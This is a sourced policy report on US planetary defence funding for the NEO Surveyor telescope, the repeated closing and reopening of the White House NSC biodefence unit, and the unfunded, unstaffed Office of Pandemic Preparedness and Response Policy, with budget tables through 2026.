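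The new status did not protect the telescope's budget. In its FY2023 request, published in early 2022, NASA asked for only about $40 million for the telescope and moved the launch from 2026 to 2028. It wanted the money for higher-priority planetary missions. Behind the Black's *NASA approves $1.2 billion asteroid-hunting space telescope* also attributes the delay to budget concerns. The planetary defence office was six years old, but it reported to the science division, which was short of money, and could not overrule it. Political hostility does not explain the decision, since the Biden administration issued a national planetary defence strategy the following year.

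Congress provided $90 million, more than twice the request, but the launch stayed in 2028. In late 2022 NASA completed a review that formally committed it to launching by June 2028 at a cost of $1.2 billion. The highest earlier estimate had been $600 million, according to Gizmodo. It isn't clear how much of the increase came from the delay. Early estimates are often too low, and NASA said that the new figures allowed for technical risks and "budgetary uncertainty beyond the development project's control". But longer projects usually cost more, because their engineers have to be paid for longer.

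In *NEO Surveyor is confirmed*, Dreier (2022) called it "vanishingly rare" for NASA to cancel a project after this review. Funding for the telescope rose from $90 million in FY2023 to $255.7 million in FY2024.

### The telescope now

Nicky Fox, NASA's science chief, told the subcommittee in May 2025 that the project was on schedule and within the 2022 budget. The main setback had been the January wildfires near Los Angeles, which closed JPL while its engineers were working on the telescope and set the work back nearly a month. Any further delay to the telescope would push back the launch, because the rest of the schedule now depended on it.

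By May 2026, teams were assembling and testing the spacecraft, according to NASA's *Near-Earth Object Surveyor* (2026). NASA plans to launch it no earlier than September 2027, nine months before the agency's promised date. NASA has hired SpaceX to launch the telescope on a Falcon 9 rocket for about $100 million.

One uncertainty is who will run JPL, which NASA owns and the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) manages. In 2026 NASA announced that it would open the contract to run the laboratory to competition for the first time since 1958. It said the change would not affect current projects.

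### Planetary defence in two requests to cut science

The White House requested $3.9 billion for NASA science for FY2026, 47% less than the year before. Congress refused, but in April 2026 the White House requested almost the same amount for FY2027. The table shows the figures for planetary defence within the planetary science division, in millions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation.

| Fiscal year and stage | Planetary science | Planetary defence | NEO Surveyor | Other planetary defence |
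|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, received | 2,764.3 | 296.7 | 255.7 | 41.0 |
| 2025, received | 2,716.7 | – | – | 41.0 |
| 2026, request | 1,891.3 | 304.2 | 266.3 | 37.9 |
| 2026, enacted | 2,541.2 | – | 300.0 | – |
| 2027, as projected in 2025 | 1,861.3 | 346.3 | 305.5 | 40.8 |
| 2027, request | 1,875.7 | – | – | – |
| 2027, House committee | 2,500.0 | – | 283.7 | – |

The planetary defence amounts for FY2024, the FY2026 request and the FY2027 projection come from NASA (2025). The FY2025 total for planetary science comes from bwebster (2026), in *FY27 President's Budget Request, Largely A Repeat*, on the American Geophysical Union's blog. The Congressional Research Service (2026) puts that total slightly higher, at $2,728 million. The last cell in the FY2025 row is the search programme's budget.

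For FY2026, the White House requested 2.5% more for planetary defence than the programme had received in FY2024, while the rest of the planetary science division would have lost 36%. All of the increase was for NEO Surveyor. The programme's remaining work, which includes the surveys and the Minor Planet Center, would have lost about 8%.

The House Science Committee's *A Review of the President's Budget Request* (2026) treats planetary defence as part of planetary science and gives no separate figure for FY2027. Dreier (2026), in *The FY 2027 NASA budget request*, compared the request with earlier budgets and counted 53 missions that NASA would probably end, ten of them in planetary science. Most of the 53 were no longer listed in the request, but NEO Surveyor was. The best available guide to the FY2027 amount is the previous year's projection of $346.3 million for all planetary defence.

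Dreier says NEO Surveyor was spared because the White House kept missions that were close to launch. It also kept Dragonfly, a probe to Saturn's moon Titan, and the Nancy Grace Roman Space Telescope, which studies dark matter and dark energy. Neither is related to asteroid impacts. NEO Surveyor's history supports him. The planetary defence office had fewer staff in 2025 than in 2022 and no permanent head, yet its telescope fared much better because by then NASA had confirmed the project and spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it.

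The Roman telescope is also evidence against this explanation. In May 2025 it was on budget and due for launch as early as autumn 2026, but the White House planned to cancel it, according to The Space Review's *An asteroid's threatened impact may still impact planetary defense* (2025). It survived and launched on 30 August 2026, as WYSO's *'A glorious dawn launch'* (2026) reported. If The Space Review was right, being nearly finished was not enough to protect a mission from planned cancellation in 2025, and the popularity of planetary defence may have helped NEO Surveyor. But a connection to asteroids did not protect every mission. OSIRIS-APEX, a spacecraft on its way to study the asteroid Apophis after it passes close to Earth in 2029, was among those at risk of cancellation in 2026.

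### What Congress did

Congress passed the FY2026 budget bill in January 2026, by 397 votes to 28 in the House and 82 to 15 in the Senate, according to The Planetary Society's *Save NASA Science coalition issues statement following bipartisan passage of H.R. 6938* (2026). President Trump signed it on 23 January. NASA science received $7.25 billion, about 1% less than the year before, and funding for planetary science fell about 6%. Negotiators had agreed on $300 million for NEO Surveyor, $33.7 million more than the White House had requested.

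By mid-November 2026, neither chamber of Congress had passed a full-year bill for FY2027. The House Appropriations Committee approved its version on 13 May, voting 32 to 28 along party lines. The bill would keep NASA's total budget at the FY2026 level but cut science by 17%. Planetary science would lose only 1.6%, while Earth science would lose 38.5%, according to Villafranca (2026), in *FY2027 Appropriations Update*. The committee set aside $283.7 million for NEO Surveyor to keep the launch on schedule. That is less than NASA had projected for the year, but extra money in FY2026 brings the two-year total to $583.7 million, about $12 million above NASA's plan.

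The Senate committee's draft, published on 12 November, would give NASA $24.9 billion and its science programmes $7.43 billion, according to Smith (2026), in *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027*. The senators also rejected the termination of all 53 missions. The full committee had not set a date to consider the bill, and the full House had not voted on its own committee's version.

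A stopgap law continues NASA's FY2026 funding until 11 December, and leaders of both parties were discussing another that would last into February or March. Democrats won control of both chambers in the November elections, and the new Congress will very likely write the final budget, according to The Planetary Society's *The Space Advocate Newsletter, November 2026* (2026). The delay affects NEO Surveyor less than it would a new project, because its work is already under way and its FY2026 funding was high.

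### Staff, grants and partner agencies

Congress protected funding better than it protected NASA's workforce. The agency lost about a fifth of its staff in 2025, according to Dreier. The planetary defence office was down to about three full-time equivalents in May 2025, and more people were still to leave NASA. Its two most senior posts had been without permanent holders since before Trump returned to office, and Kelly Fast was the acting Planetary Defense Officer when 2024 YR4 became a concern.

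The telescope could keep to its schedule because it depends little on the office's staff. JPL is developing it, NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama manages the programme, contractors build the hardware, and the office oversees the work from headquarters. The office has no such support for its coordination duties, so losing even one person matters more there.

The budget requests also had effects before Congress voted on them. In 2025 Fox delayed NASA's annual call for research proposals until she had seen the outline of the FY2026 request, so that scientists would not write proposals NASA might be unable to fund. In 2026 the White House budget office proposed new rules for federal grants that would give political appointees control over new awards and make it easier for agencies to end existing ones, according to The Planetary Society's *Save NASA Science Action Hub*. Asteroid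 surveys rely heavily on grants. The stopgap law suspends the rules only until it expires.

Other agencies that planetary defence depends on also faced cuts. At the May 2025 hearing, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, said that planetary defence draws on many agencies and questioned whether their expertise would last. The White House proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's budget by more than half in both years. The foundation helps pay for the Vera Rubin Observatory in Chile, which astronomers expect to become a major source of asteroid discoveries. NASA's planetary defence office has an agreement with the foundation but no control over its budget.

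### The effect of asteroid 2024 YR4

The estimated chance that 2024 YR4 would hit Earth peaked at 3.1% on 18 February 2025, a few days before astronomers ruled out an impact. The asteroid was between 40 and 90 metres across, smaller than the objects that Congress had told NASA to find. NASA used its formal notification procedure for the first time to warn of the asteroid. Janet Petro, the acting administrator, chaired a meeting with other agencies, where NASA had to explain the situation to officials who had been in their jobs for only a few weeks. Fox said the experience had resolved some minor problems in the process.

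The asteroid drew much attention to planetary defence. On 14 February Jared Isaacman, then Trump's nominee to lead NASA, wrote on social media that planetary defence seemed "disproportionately underfunded" for the risk, though he thought NASA could reduce some other science. At the hearing in May, George Whitesides, a Democratic congressman from California, asked whether NASA should spend more on finding asteroids. Members of both parties praised the office's work.

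But little new money can be traced to the asteroid. The FY2026 request included $10.6 million more for the telescope than in FY2024, a normal increase for a project approaching launch, and less for the rest of planetary defence. Congress later added $33.7 million for the telescope, which the asteroid may have made easier to approve. Public support was already strong. At the hearing, the subcommittee's Republican chairman cited a Pew survey from July 2023 in which 60% of respondents called monitoring asteroids a top priority for NASA, while 12% said the same of sending people to the Moon. Isaacman became NASA's administrator and in 2026 went before Congress to defend the White House's proposed cuts to the agency, although officials had largely drafted them before his confirmation.

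### Who defended the money

Most opponents of the cuts defended NASA science as a whole. The Planetary Society had made NEO Surveyor a top priority in the years before NASA confirmed it. In 2025 and 2026 it instead led the Save NASA Science campaign with more than 20 partner organisations, including professional societies, labour unions and industry associations. All seven living former heads of NASA science signed a joint letter against the FY2026 cuts, according to Astronomy's *Senate appropriations committee pushes back on 2026 NASA budget cuts*. In spring 2026, 103 House members and 22 senators asked for $9 billion for NASA science in FY2027, well above the $7.25 billion it had. Democrat Judy Chu and Republican Don Bacon, co-chairs of the congressional Planetary Science Caucus, led the House letter and publicly opposed the new budget request.

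In May 2025, four Democratic senators asked for at least $320 million specifically for NEO Surveyor in FY2026 (Office of Senator Kelly, 2025). In their letter, Mark Kelly of Arizona, Alex Padilla and Adam Schiff of California, and Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico cited Congress's search targets and the National Academies, but didn't mention 2024 YR4. They listed institutions involved in the telescope, including the University of Arizona and, in California, JPL, Caltech and the detector maker Teledyne. Local jobs probably mattered to some of the senators, but they can't be the whole reason for the request, because New Mexico has no institution on the list and no senator signed from Colorado or Utah, where contractors work on the spacecraft.

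U.S. Congress' *H.R. 7273* (2026), a NASA authorization bill that the House science committee approved that year, has a separate section on planetary defence. The bill would not provide any money by itself.

Both kinds of support helped the telescope. The campaign for NASA science kept the division's budget nearly whole, so the telescope did not have to compete for money in a much smaller division. The senators and the appropriations committees set aside a specific amount for the telescope, which makes it harder for NASA to spend the money elsewhere, as the agency proposed in 2022. The much smaller budget for surveys and follow-up had fewer defenders of its own.

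### Planetary defence after the launch

In 2025, NASA projected that its planetary defence budget would fall from $346.3 million in FY2027 to $81 million in FY2028, once the telescope is in space. The telescope would need $37.1 million of that, leaving about $44 million for all other planetary defence work, which is close to the current level and far too little for another large spacecraft.

The Minor Planet Center's workload will grow at the same time. Its director, Matthew Payne, told the House subcommittee that NEO Surveyor and the Rubin Observatory together would send the centre ten times as much data on near-Earth objects as all other current sources combined. The centre needs better hardware and software to handle the data, but its funding comes from the part of the budget that the White House proposed to cut in FY2026.

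A lack of money has already limited other planetary defence missions. A national panel of planetary scientists recommended a mission that NASA could send quickly to inspect a small asteroid, as practice for a real threat. Scientists have also urged NASA to send two small spacecraft called Janus to Apophis before the asteroid's close approach in April 2029. NASA put the spacecraft into storage after cancelling their original mission in 2023. Fox told the subcommittee that NASA had looked for partners for such a visit and found no workable plan without "significant budget from us that we actually didn't have".

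## The National Security Council's biodefence unit, repeatedly closed and reopened

Since 1998 the White House has had, on and off, a small unit responsible for epidemics and biological weapons. For most of that time it has belonged to the staff of the National Security Council (NSC), the body through which the president coordinates foreign and defence policy. Congress created the council, but its staff works in teams called directorates, which the president or the national security adviser can open, merge or close without anyone's approval. Presidents of both parties have used that freedom, abolishing the unit in 2001 and 2009, merging it into a larger one in 2018 and letting it shrink to one part-time employee in 2025.

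Congress funds the NSC staff as a whole, with no budget line for biodefence, so the best record of the unit's condition is which posts it had and who held them.

| Date | President | Change to the unit | Outbreak or attack around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1998 | Clinton | Health adviser joins the NSC staff | HIV epidemic |
| Early 2001 | G. W. Bush | Closure | None |
| By November 2002 | G. W. Bush | New biodefence office of five people | Anthrax letters, autumn 2001 |
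| 2009 | Obama | Closure, with duties split between two teams | H1N1 influenza pandemic |
| Autumn 2016 | Obama | New directorate for global health security and biodefence | West African Ebola epidemic, 2014–16 |
| May 2018 | Trump | Merger with two other directorates | New Ebola outbreak in Congo |
| January 2021 | Biden | Return of the directorate by executive order | Covid-19 |
| January 2025 | Trump | End of that order, though a small team stays | Bird flu |
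| July 2025 | Trump | Resignation of the unit's head | Bird flu |
| By July 2026 | Trump | New director of bioresponse | Ebola in Congo |

### The first post and its two closures

The Clinton administration was the first to formally treat preparing for disease as a matter of national security, according to Government Executive's *Ebola Returns Just as the White House Loses Its Top Biodefense Expert* (2018). Kenneth Bernard, an epidemiologist in the US Public Health Service, joined the NSC staff in August 1998, according to his biography at the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel. When George W. Bush took office in January 2001, his team abolished Bernard's job.

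Bernard told PBS NewsHour in March 2020 that new foreign policy officials regarded his work as a health matter and passed it to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). He said they would never have closed the NSC's Russia office because somebody had no interest in Russia. Bernard was defending his old job, but the Obama administration closed the biodefence office again eight years later, so party politics probably had little to do with the closures.

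The White House brought the job back in response to the anthrax letters of autumn 2001. Bernard recalled that it "suddenly" recreated an office, with five people and himself at its head, although his biography dates his appointment to November 2002, a year after the letters. The office belonged to the Homeland Security Council, which Bush had set up alongside the National Security Council to deal with threats inside the country. In 2004 Bernard told Government Executive that he brought departments together to agree on a common policy and tried to make those that had to carry it out feel that it was theirs.

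The office focused mainly on terrorism, but the council's biodefence staff also planned for natural outbreaks. Richard Hatchett, the council's director for biodefence policy in 2005–06, was a principal author of the plan to carry out the national pandemic influenza strategy, according to CISAC, a research centre at Stanford University.

In 2009 President Obama merged the Homeland Security Council's staff into the NSC's. The senior biodefence post and the organisation under it disappeared, as The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, complained. Two NSC teams, one for resilience and one for weapons of mass destruction, took over the duties. Bernard thought that the new officials saw no big epidemic coming and considered the subject unimportant. That explanation fits the timing poorly, because the H1N1 influenza pandemic began the same year. The merger is a simpler explanation, since the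 biodefence office was part of the Homeland Security Council.

### The directorate that followed Ebola

The split arrangement was in place when Ebola spread through West Africa in 2014. Many agencies tried to coordinate their own efforts, and after a chaotic start, Obama in October appointed Ron Klain as "Ebola czar" to direct them all. The epidemic caused more than 27,000 cases and 11,000 deaths.

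*Health Security Downgraded at the White House*, a 2018 commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the new directorate directly to the costly mishandling of that response and dates its founding to autumn 2016. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *NSC Directorate for Global Health Security and Biodefense Dissolved* gives 2014, perhaps counting from when the White House first assigned staff to the work. Beth Cameron, who led the directorate, said that one of its main jobs was to coordinate with other countries and spot problems before they became much harder to solve, according to Media Matters' *Former director of pandemic office disbanded by Trump* (2020).

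The directorate survived its first change of president. Tim Ziemer, a retired rear admiral who had run the US government's malaria programme, led it for more than a year from 2017. It ran into trouble when John Bolton became national security adviser in April 2018 and reorganised the NSC staff.

Ziemer left on 8 May, the day the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared a new Ebola outbreak, and the White House did not replace him, according to the Press Herald. CSIS wrote that the administration had dismissed him, but an NSC spokesperson said he had left "on the warmest of terms", as Williams reported in The Scientist. The same week, Trump asked Congress to cancel $252 million set aside for Ebola. The NSC said the reorganisation was meant to reduce bureaucracy by combining offices with similar missions.

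Most of the team stayed in the White House. Andrea Hall, the senior director for weapons of mass destruction and biodefence, now supervised Ziemer's remaining staff. Some moved to a unit for international organisations. But the council no longer had a senior official who worked only on disease.

### Whether the merger slowed the response to Covid-19

The dispute became public in March 2020, as Covid-19 spread through the United States. According to The Daily Signal's *The Truth About the Charge That Trump ‘Eliminated’ White House Pandemic Office*, Cameron wrote in the Washington Post on 13 March that closing the office had clearly contributed to a sluggish domestic response, though she acknowledged that biological experts remained in the White House. Three days later the Post published a reply, *No, the White House didn’t ‘dissolve’ its pandemic response office*, by Tim Morrison, who had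 run the merged directorate for a year from 2018.

Morrison said that the NSC had combined three overlapping directorates, covering arms control, terrorism with weapons of mass destruction, and global health and biodefence. He wrote that he had inherited a strong staff and that later cuts to the NSC had not touched its biodefence members. He listed the team's work as a national biodefence strategy, a presidential memorandum to carry it out, an order on modernising influenza vaccines, and coordination of the US response to Ebola in Congo.

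The strategy is good evidence for his position. Congress had wanted it by March 2017, and Ziemer was still overseeing work on it when he left in May 2018. The accompanying memorandum is dated 18 September 2018, four months after the merger. Ziemer's team had presumably done some of the drafting, but the merged directorate finished the strategy.

Cameron's side had evidence from before the pandemic. Between January and August 2019, HHS ran Crimson Contagion, a simulated influenza pandemic. A draft report that October described a federal government that was underfunded, unprepared and uncoordinated, according to KFF Health News. In November 2019 a CSIS panel urged the White House to restore the directorate. The criticism was therefore not simply a product of the 2020 election, contrary to what Morrison implied. But the exercise tested the whole government, and no comparable exercise from the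 directorate's short life exists to show whether coordination was any better then.

The fullest relevant after-action review is the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Historically Unprepared* (2022). Its staff held more than 90 interviews and briefings and read over 70,000 pages of documents. They blamed two decades of thin funding, overlapping legal powers, plans written mainly for influenza, a faulty test kit and a shortage of masks and gowns. The summary of their conclusions does not list the 2018 merger as a cause. Democrats wrote the review, as CBS News' *Senate report spotlights systemic problems behind early COVID response missteps* noted, and they had little reason to spare Trump. The omission doesn't rule out the merger as a cause, but it suggests that they didn't consider it a leading one.

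Their account of early 2020 also makes it hard to blame the delay on the missing directorate. In late January the deputy national security adviser heard directly from Chinese scientists that the virus was spreading out of control and that about half of cases had no symptoms. He or his staff told the president immediately, so the warning did reach him through the NSC. The administration nevertheless waited until 16 March, 55 days after the first confirmed US case, to begin its first broad attempt to slow the spread nationwide.

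The critics have a stronger case that leadership was unclear. The NSC coordinated the response for about two weeks in January, HHS then led a White House task force, Vice President Pence took over on 26 February, and FEMA became the lead agency on 19 March. Some senior officials learned of these changes from the news. Cameron and Klain had warned in 2018 that nobody would know who was leading. A senior director for epidemics could have planned the handovers, but the underlying confusion was older, because one law gave HHS the lead in a pandemic and another gave FEMA the lead in disaster relief.

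Some failures attributed to the merger also predate it. The Obama NSC left a pandemic "playbook" of steps to take in an outbreak. According to Just Security, Trump officials received a briefing on it in 2017, while the separate directorate still existed, but did not adopt it as their strategy. An NSC official said in 2020 that newer policies had replaced it.

GAO's *Biodefense* (2021) examined response plans, exercises and real incidents from 2009 to 2019, a period that includes years before and after the merger. It recommended that agencies define the capabilities they needed for a major biological incident and follow up on lessons from exercises, as the American Hospital Association (2021) summarised. The evidence shows that the government lost a full-time senior advocate in 2018 and was still poorly coordinated in 2019. It does not show that keeping the directorate would have made the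 decisions of February and March 2020 come earlier. Morrison's claim that merging made the team stronger also has no independent support.

### Biden's order and its revocation

President Biden restored the unit on his first day in office, 20 January 2021. His executive order required the NSC to have a Directorate on Global Health Security and Biodefense under a senior director, who during the pandemic reported to both the national security adviser and the new Covid-19 coordinator (White House, 2021). The order also made the national security adviser responsible for coordinating preparations for biological threats, overriding part of the 2018 memorandum. Cameron returned to rebuild the office she had led under Obama, according to Moniz and Rohlfing, the heads of the non-profit where she then worked.

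Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, exactly four years after it was signed. The revocation is a single sentence in the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From the World Health Organization* (2025). In the next sentence, Trump told the national security adviser to set up whatever directorates "he deems necessary and appropriate" for public health and biosecurity. The adviser could now decide how large the unit should be, or whether to have one.

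### Gerald Parker's six months

In February 2025 CBS News and other outlets reported that Gerald Parker would lead the White House pandemic office, a separate body created by Congress. Parker, a veterinarian, had commanded the Army's main laboratory for dangerous infectious diseases and had chaired a federal biosecurity panel under Biden. Ashish Jha, Biden's last Covid-19 coordinator, called him a very good choice. Infectious disease experts were relieved, according to STAT's *Top White House pandemic preparedness official resigns, officials say* (2025).

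A former leader of the pandemic office wrote in Think Global Health that, contrary to the reports, Parker had become the NSC's senior director for biosecurity and pandemic response. A small team from the Biden years was still there when he started, but its members gradually left.

Officials told STAT that Parker spent months trying to rebuild the directorate while the White House prevented him from hiring. *Federal Infrastructure Devoid of Pandemic Preparedness*, by the newsletter writer hogvet51, reproduced parts of STAT's story. When Parker resigned in July 2025, after about six months, he had no administrative staff of his own and left behind one part-time employee. The White House denied any loss of expertise and said it had moved his portfolio to the Homeland Security Council. Several officials replied that the directorate did not function, regardless of its place on the organisation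 chart.

STAT relied on anonymous sources, and the Think Global Health article came from someone with a personal stake in the offices the administration was emptying. But the two accounts agree on the main facts, and the White House's response discussed where the work belonged without naming anyone who was doing it.

### Rachel Idowu's return

The White House began to rebuild a year later, during an Ebola outbreak in Congo that was on course to become the largest on record. By July 2026 it had brought Rachel Idowu back to the NSC as director of bioresponse, according to NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely*. Idowu, a career epidemiologist at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had worked on the 2014 Ebola response. By then the White House had also sent one official to the separate pandemic office.

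Former officials praised Idowu but doubted that she could do the job alone. She is a director, a rank below Parker's title of senior director, and senior directors normally head NSC directorates. A White House spokesperson told NOTUS that the national security, homeland security and domestic policy councils were handling pandemic preparedness together. In August two former government experts told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the NSC's health security unit had shut. These accounts can both be true if Idowu has a post but no directorate.

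The empty posts have delayed at least one piece of work. In 2025 Trump paused research that could make germs more dangerous, and his order gave the White House science office deadlines of 90 to 180 days for new rules. The office had not published them by July 2026. A former official told NOTUS that the people responsible at the NSC and the science office kept changing.

### The case for merging, and the reply

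When Parker left, the administration said that other councils were handling the work. This response is part of a serious argument against dedicated offices. Morrison wrote that the NSC staff had quadrupled between the Clinton years and Obama's second term, to nearly 400 people. Robert Gates, defence secretary under Bush and Obama, was among those who thought it too large and too involved in running operations. If every emergency creates a new directorate, the president's staff grows until it competes with the departments it should coordinate. Specialists in arms control, terrorism and disease also share much of the same knowledge, so separate teams may duplicate one another's work.

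Small units also have no authority over departments. The NSC's senior director for biodefence has never controlled a stockpile, a laboratory or a department's budget. Even under Biden's order, the power to summon department heads belonged to the national security adviser and the Covid-19 coordinator. An office of five people cannot settle which of two laws applies when HHS and FEMA both have a claim to lead. On this view, the government would gain more by clarifying the departments' duties and holding their heads to them.

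The objection to merging duties is that they lose out to daily crises. Thomas Inglesby, who directed the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, thought Hall an excellent choice in 2018 but pointed out that her team now had to worry about North Korea and Iran as well. Klain predicted that epidemics would always come second and that the staff would concentrate on deliberate attacks. Morrison's list of achievements includes Ebola and influenza vaccines, which counts against Klain's prediction about deliberate attacks. It is hard to test whether epidemics came second, because nobody has published how Morrison's staff divided its time.

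The years after 2009 are better evidence for the critics. Obama had divided the work between two teams with other responsibilities, and he had to appoint a czar in the middle of the Ebola epidemic. The 2025 transfer to the Homeland Security Council may repeat the pattern. The newsletter writer hogvet51 expected the council to give pandemics little attention because Stephen Miller, the homeland security adviser, was concentrating on deportations.

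Merging can work if a senior official keeps the duty and has the staff to carry it out, as Hall and Morrison did. The 2025 change met neither condition. But a dedicated directorate is not enough by itself, since the NSC had one on paper when Parker could not hire anyone.

A working group's February 2026 proposal, reposted by The Republic of Agora (2026), is meant to address the lack of rank. It would create a White House Office of Biopreparedness as a senior directorate of the NSC, with authority to integrate all agencies' biopreparedness budgets and a duty to give Congress a single investment plan. The unit would then have influence over spending for the first time. If a president created the office by order alone, the next president could still close it on the first day in office.

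## The White House pandemic office that Congress created

In January 2025 President Trump ended the requirement for a biodefence directorate on the NSC staff with one sentence. He could do so because the requirement came from his predecessor's executive order. By then the White House had a second body for the same hazard, the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy (OPPR), which Congress had created and no president could abolish. By the end of June 2025 OPPR had no staff, although the law had not changed, so being established by law had not been enough to protect it.

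### What Congress wrote

Congress created the office in the PREVENT Pandemics Act, its first broad reform of pandemic policy after Covid-19 began. The Senate health committee approved a version in March 2022 that drew on 41 other bills and on ideas from 35 senators, according to *PREVENT Pandemics Act (P.L. 117-328, Division FF, Title II)* (Sekar, 2023). Congress attached a revised version to its annual spending law for FY2023, which took effect on 29 December 2022. Most of the act deals with agencies of the health department (HHS), and only one section covers the White House office.

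The U.S. Code section *Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy* opens with "There is established", so the office exists in law whether or not a president wants it. The president appoints its director without a Senate vote, at a pay grade one step below a cabinet secretary's. The director sits on the National Security Council and the Domestic Policy Council and is the president's principal adviser on pandemics.

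The director must coordinate federal preparations for biological threats, chair a working group of departments that meets regularly, oversee exercises, and see that agencies act on the lessons of those exercises as far as is feasible. The director and the health secretary co-chair the body that plans the government's work on emergency vaccines and drugs. Within ten days of the start of a federal response to a serious outbreak, the director must appoint someone to deal with industry.

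The director has little power to carry out these duties. The director gives departments "strategic direction" but cannot make them follow it. Agencies may give the director information but do not have to. The director can borrow an agency's staff only if its head agrees, and consults the White House budget office about spending but cannot approve or reject any agency's budget. All of this must fit existing laws and the government's general disaster plan, so the section leaves in place the overlap between HHS and the disaster agency FEMA that caused confusion in 2020.

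The section does not require the director to hire any staff. The director "may" appoint "not more than 25" employees, and the president may add up to two associate directors. Congress set no deadline for appointing a director and named nobody to take over when the post is vacant. Almost every duty in the section is assigned to the director personally, so during a vacancy no official is failing to perform those duties. The section provides no money and names no amount for Congress to provide later.

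### A quarter of a million dollars

Congress created the office in the same law that funded the rest of the government for FY2023, but set aside no money for it. That year the White House moved $250,000 to the office from Unanticipated Needs, a fund of about $1 million a year that the president can use for unforeseen matters of national interest, security or defence. According to the Executive Office of the President's *Congressional Budget Submission Fiscal Year 2025*, the office spent $37,000 in FY2023 and planned to spend the remaining $213,000 in FY2024. The money paid for one full-time equivalent in each year.

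| Fiscal year | President's request | New money | Spent | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | none | $250,000 from the president's fund | $37,000 | 1 on its own payroll |
| 2024 | none | – | $213,000 (planned) | 1 on its own payroll, 15 to more than 20 in all |
| 2025 | $6.2 million | none | $195.70 | 6 in January 2025, none by the end of June |
| 2026 | none | – | – | 1 from July 2026 |

The office probably spent less than it planned in FY2024. Its accounts still held almost $164,000 when FY2025 began, according to the Treasury Department's *Appropriations, Outlays, and Balances*. Unless the office received another transfer in FY2024, it had paid out about $86,000 since it opened.

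The White House requested no money for the office in FY2024. The Executive Office of the President explained that it had sent that year's budget to Congress shortly after the act passed. That reasonably explains the omission from the original budget, but presidents can amend a budget after submitting it, and the Biden administration knew the office had no funding of its own when it opened in the summer of 2023. The first proper request, for FY2025, came more than a year after the act became law.

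That request was for $6.2 million and 27 full-time equivalents, one fewer than the legal maximum, counting the director and two associates. Pay and benefits made up 89% of the money, and most of the rest was for travel, equipment and outside services.

Congress never considered the request in an ordinary spending law. It funded all of FY2025 through a stopgap, and OPPR had no earlier funding for it to continue. Treasury's accounts show no new money for the office that year and total spending of $195.70. About $163,600 remained at the end of the year, but the office could not make new commitments with it because the money had been available for that only in FY2023 and FY2024. The president's fund paid out about $467,000 in FY2025. Treasury does not break that sum down by purpose, so some of it may have supported pandemic work.

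For FY2026, the chapter of the president's budget that covers the Executive Office of the President has no entry for OPPR at all.

### Other offices with the same legal standing

Several other White House coordinating offices are also based on acts of Congress, and most of them kept their funding. The table gives amounts in millions of dollars. The FY2025 figures come from the Treasury Department, and the rest come from White House budget documents.

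| Office | Received, FY2025 | Request, FY2026 | Full-time equivalents, FY2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Drug Control Policy (running costs) | 21.8 | 21.8 | 64 |
| National Cyber Director | 21.7 | 20.0 | 65 |
| National Space Council | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4 |
| Intellectual Property Enforcement Coordinator | 1.9 | none | 2 |
| Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy | none | none | 1 (estimate) |

The National Cyber Director is the closest match to OPPR. Congress created the post in a defence law for FY2021, two years before OPPR, with the similar task of advising the president and coordinating departments that have far more money. By FY2023 it had a budget line of $21.9 million. In his first full budget request after returning to office, Trump requested $20 million and 85 full-time equivalents for it, a funding cut of about 8%.

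The two offices' budget histories explain this better than the difference in law between them, which is too small to account for it. Under a stopgap, an office with a budget line keeps its money unless somebody acts to take it away. OPPR had no line, and nobody acted to give it one under Biden or Trump.

Having its own budget line does not protect an office from cuts. The White House requested no money for the intellectual property coordinator in FY2026 and said so in its budget. It also proposed moving the drug policy office's grant programmes to other departments. Congress could see both proposals and refuse them. OPPR had no budget line, so the budget left it out without explanation.

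The cyber office also had other advantages, including two more years to hire people and publish a national strategy, so the comparison cannot show that $6.2 million would have saved OPPR. Still, a president who was cutting other parts of the government kept funding a White House coordinating office that already had a budget.

### Steering an agency with $3.6 billion

Much of what OPPR was meant to steer sits in one HHS agency, the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR). ASPR keeps the national stockpile of emergency medical supplies and includes the authority that pays companies to develop vaccines and drugs against biological threats. Its budget is roughly $3.6 billion a year. OPPR's FY2025 request was about 1/580 of that amount, and the $250,000 transfer was about 1/14,400.

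Such a gap is normal for a coordinating office. The harder problem is authority. The head of ASPR is by law the health secretary's principal adviser on medical preparedness, and the director of OPPR is the president's principal adviser on almost the same subject. The head of ASPR needs the Senate's consent and runs an agency, while the director of OPPR has only the president's backing. If the president shows no interest, ASPR can ignore the office without consequence.

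Outsiders can easily confuse OPPR with ASPR. When the Senate health committee voted in 2026 to approve Sean Kaufman, whose post is in ASPR, CIDRAP ran the headline *Nominees to lead CDC, pandemic preparedness office move forward*. *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government*, from the health policy research organisation KFF, places Kaufman in ASPR and lists the OPPR director separately.

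### Staff on other payrolls

Paul Friedrichs, a retired major general, led the office under Biden. Accounts of its peak size differ. In Think Global Health's *White House Empties Office for U.S. Pandemic Policy*, one of its former leaders put the team at more than 20 experts, while NOTUS reported 15 employees in 2024. The larger number may include advisers and borrowed staff whom NOTUS did not count.

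Neither number is compatible with the office having only one person on its payroll. Nearly everyone who worked there must have been on the payroll of another agency or another part of the White House, which the law permits. The new administration could therefore empty the office by letting their assignments end.

According to Think Global Health, the Trump administration inherited six staff members in January 2025, and the last of them had left by the end of June. Most of the decline in staff from the office's peak therefore happened before or at the inauguration. Political appointees normally leave when the president changes, but it was unusual that nobody replaced them.

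Sources disagree about whether the office had a director in those months. NOTUS wrote that the administration had appointed Gerald Parker to lead it and that he resigned. The New Republic's *Trump’s Pandemic Preparedness Team Is Just One Person* repeated that the office's head had resigned, but it was largely summarising NOTUS. According to the former leader, Parker ran only the NSC's biosecurity directorate. This account is more convincing because the former leader knew both offices, while the other reports probably go back to the press announcements of February 2025.

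The directorship that Congress created was vacant for about a year if Parker held the post, and for more than 17 months, from the inauguration until July 2026, if he did not.

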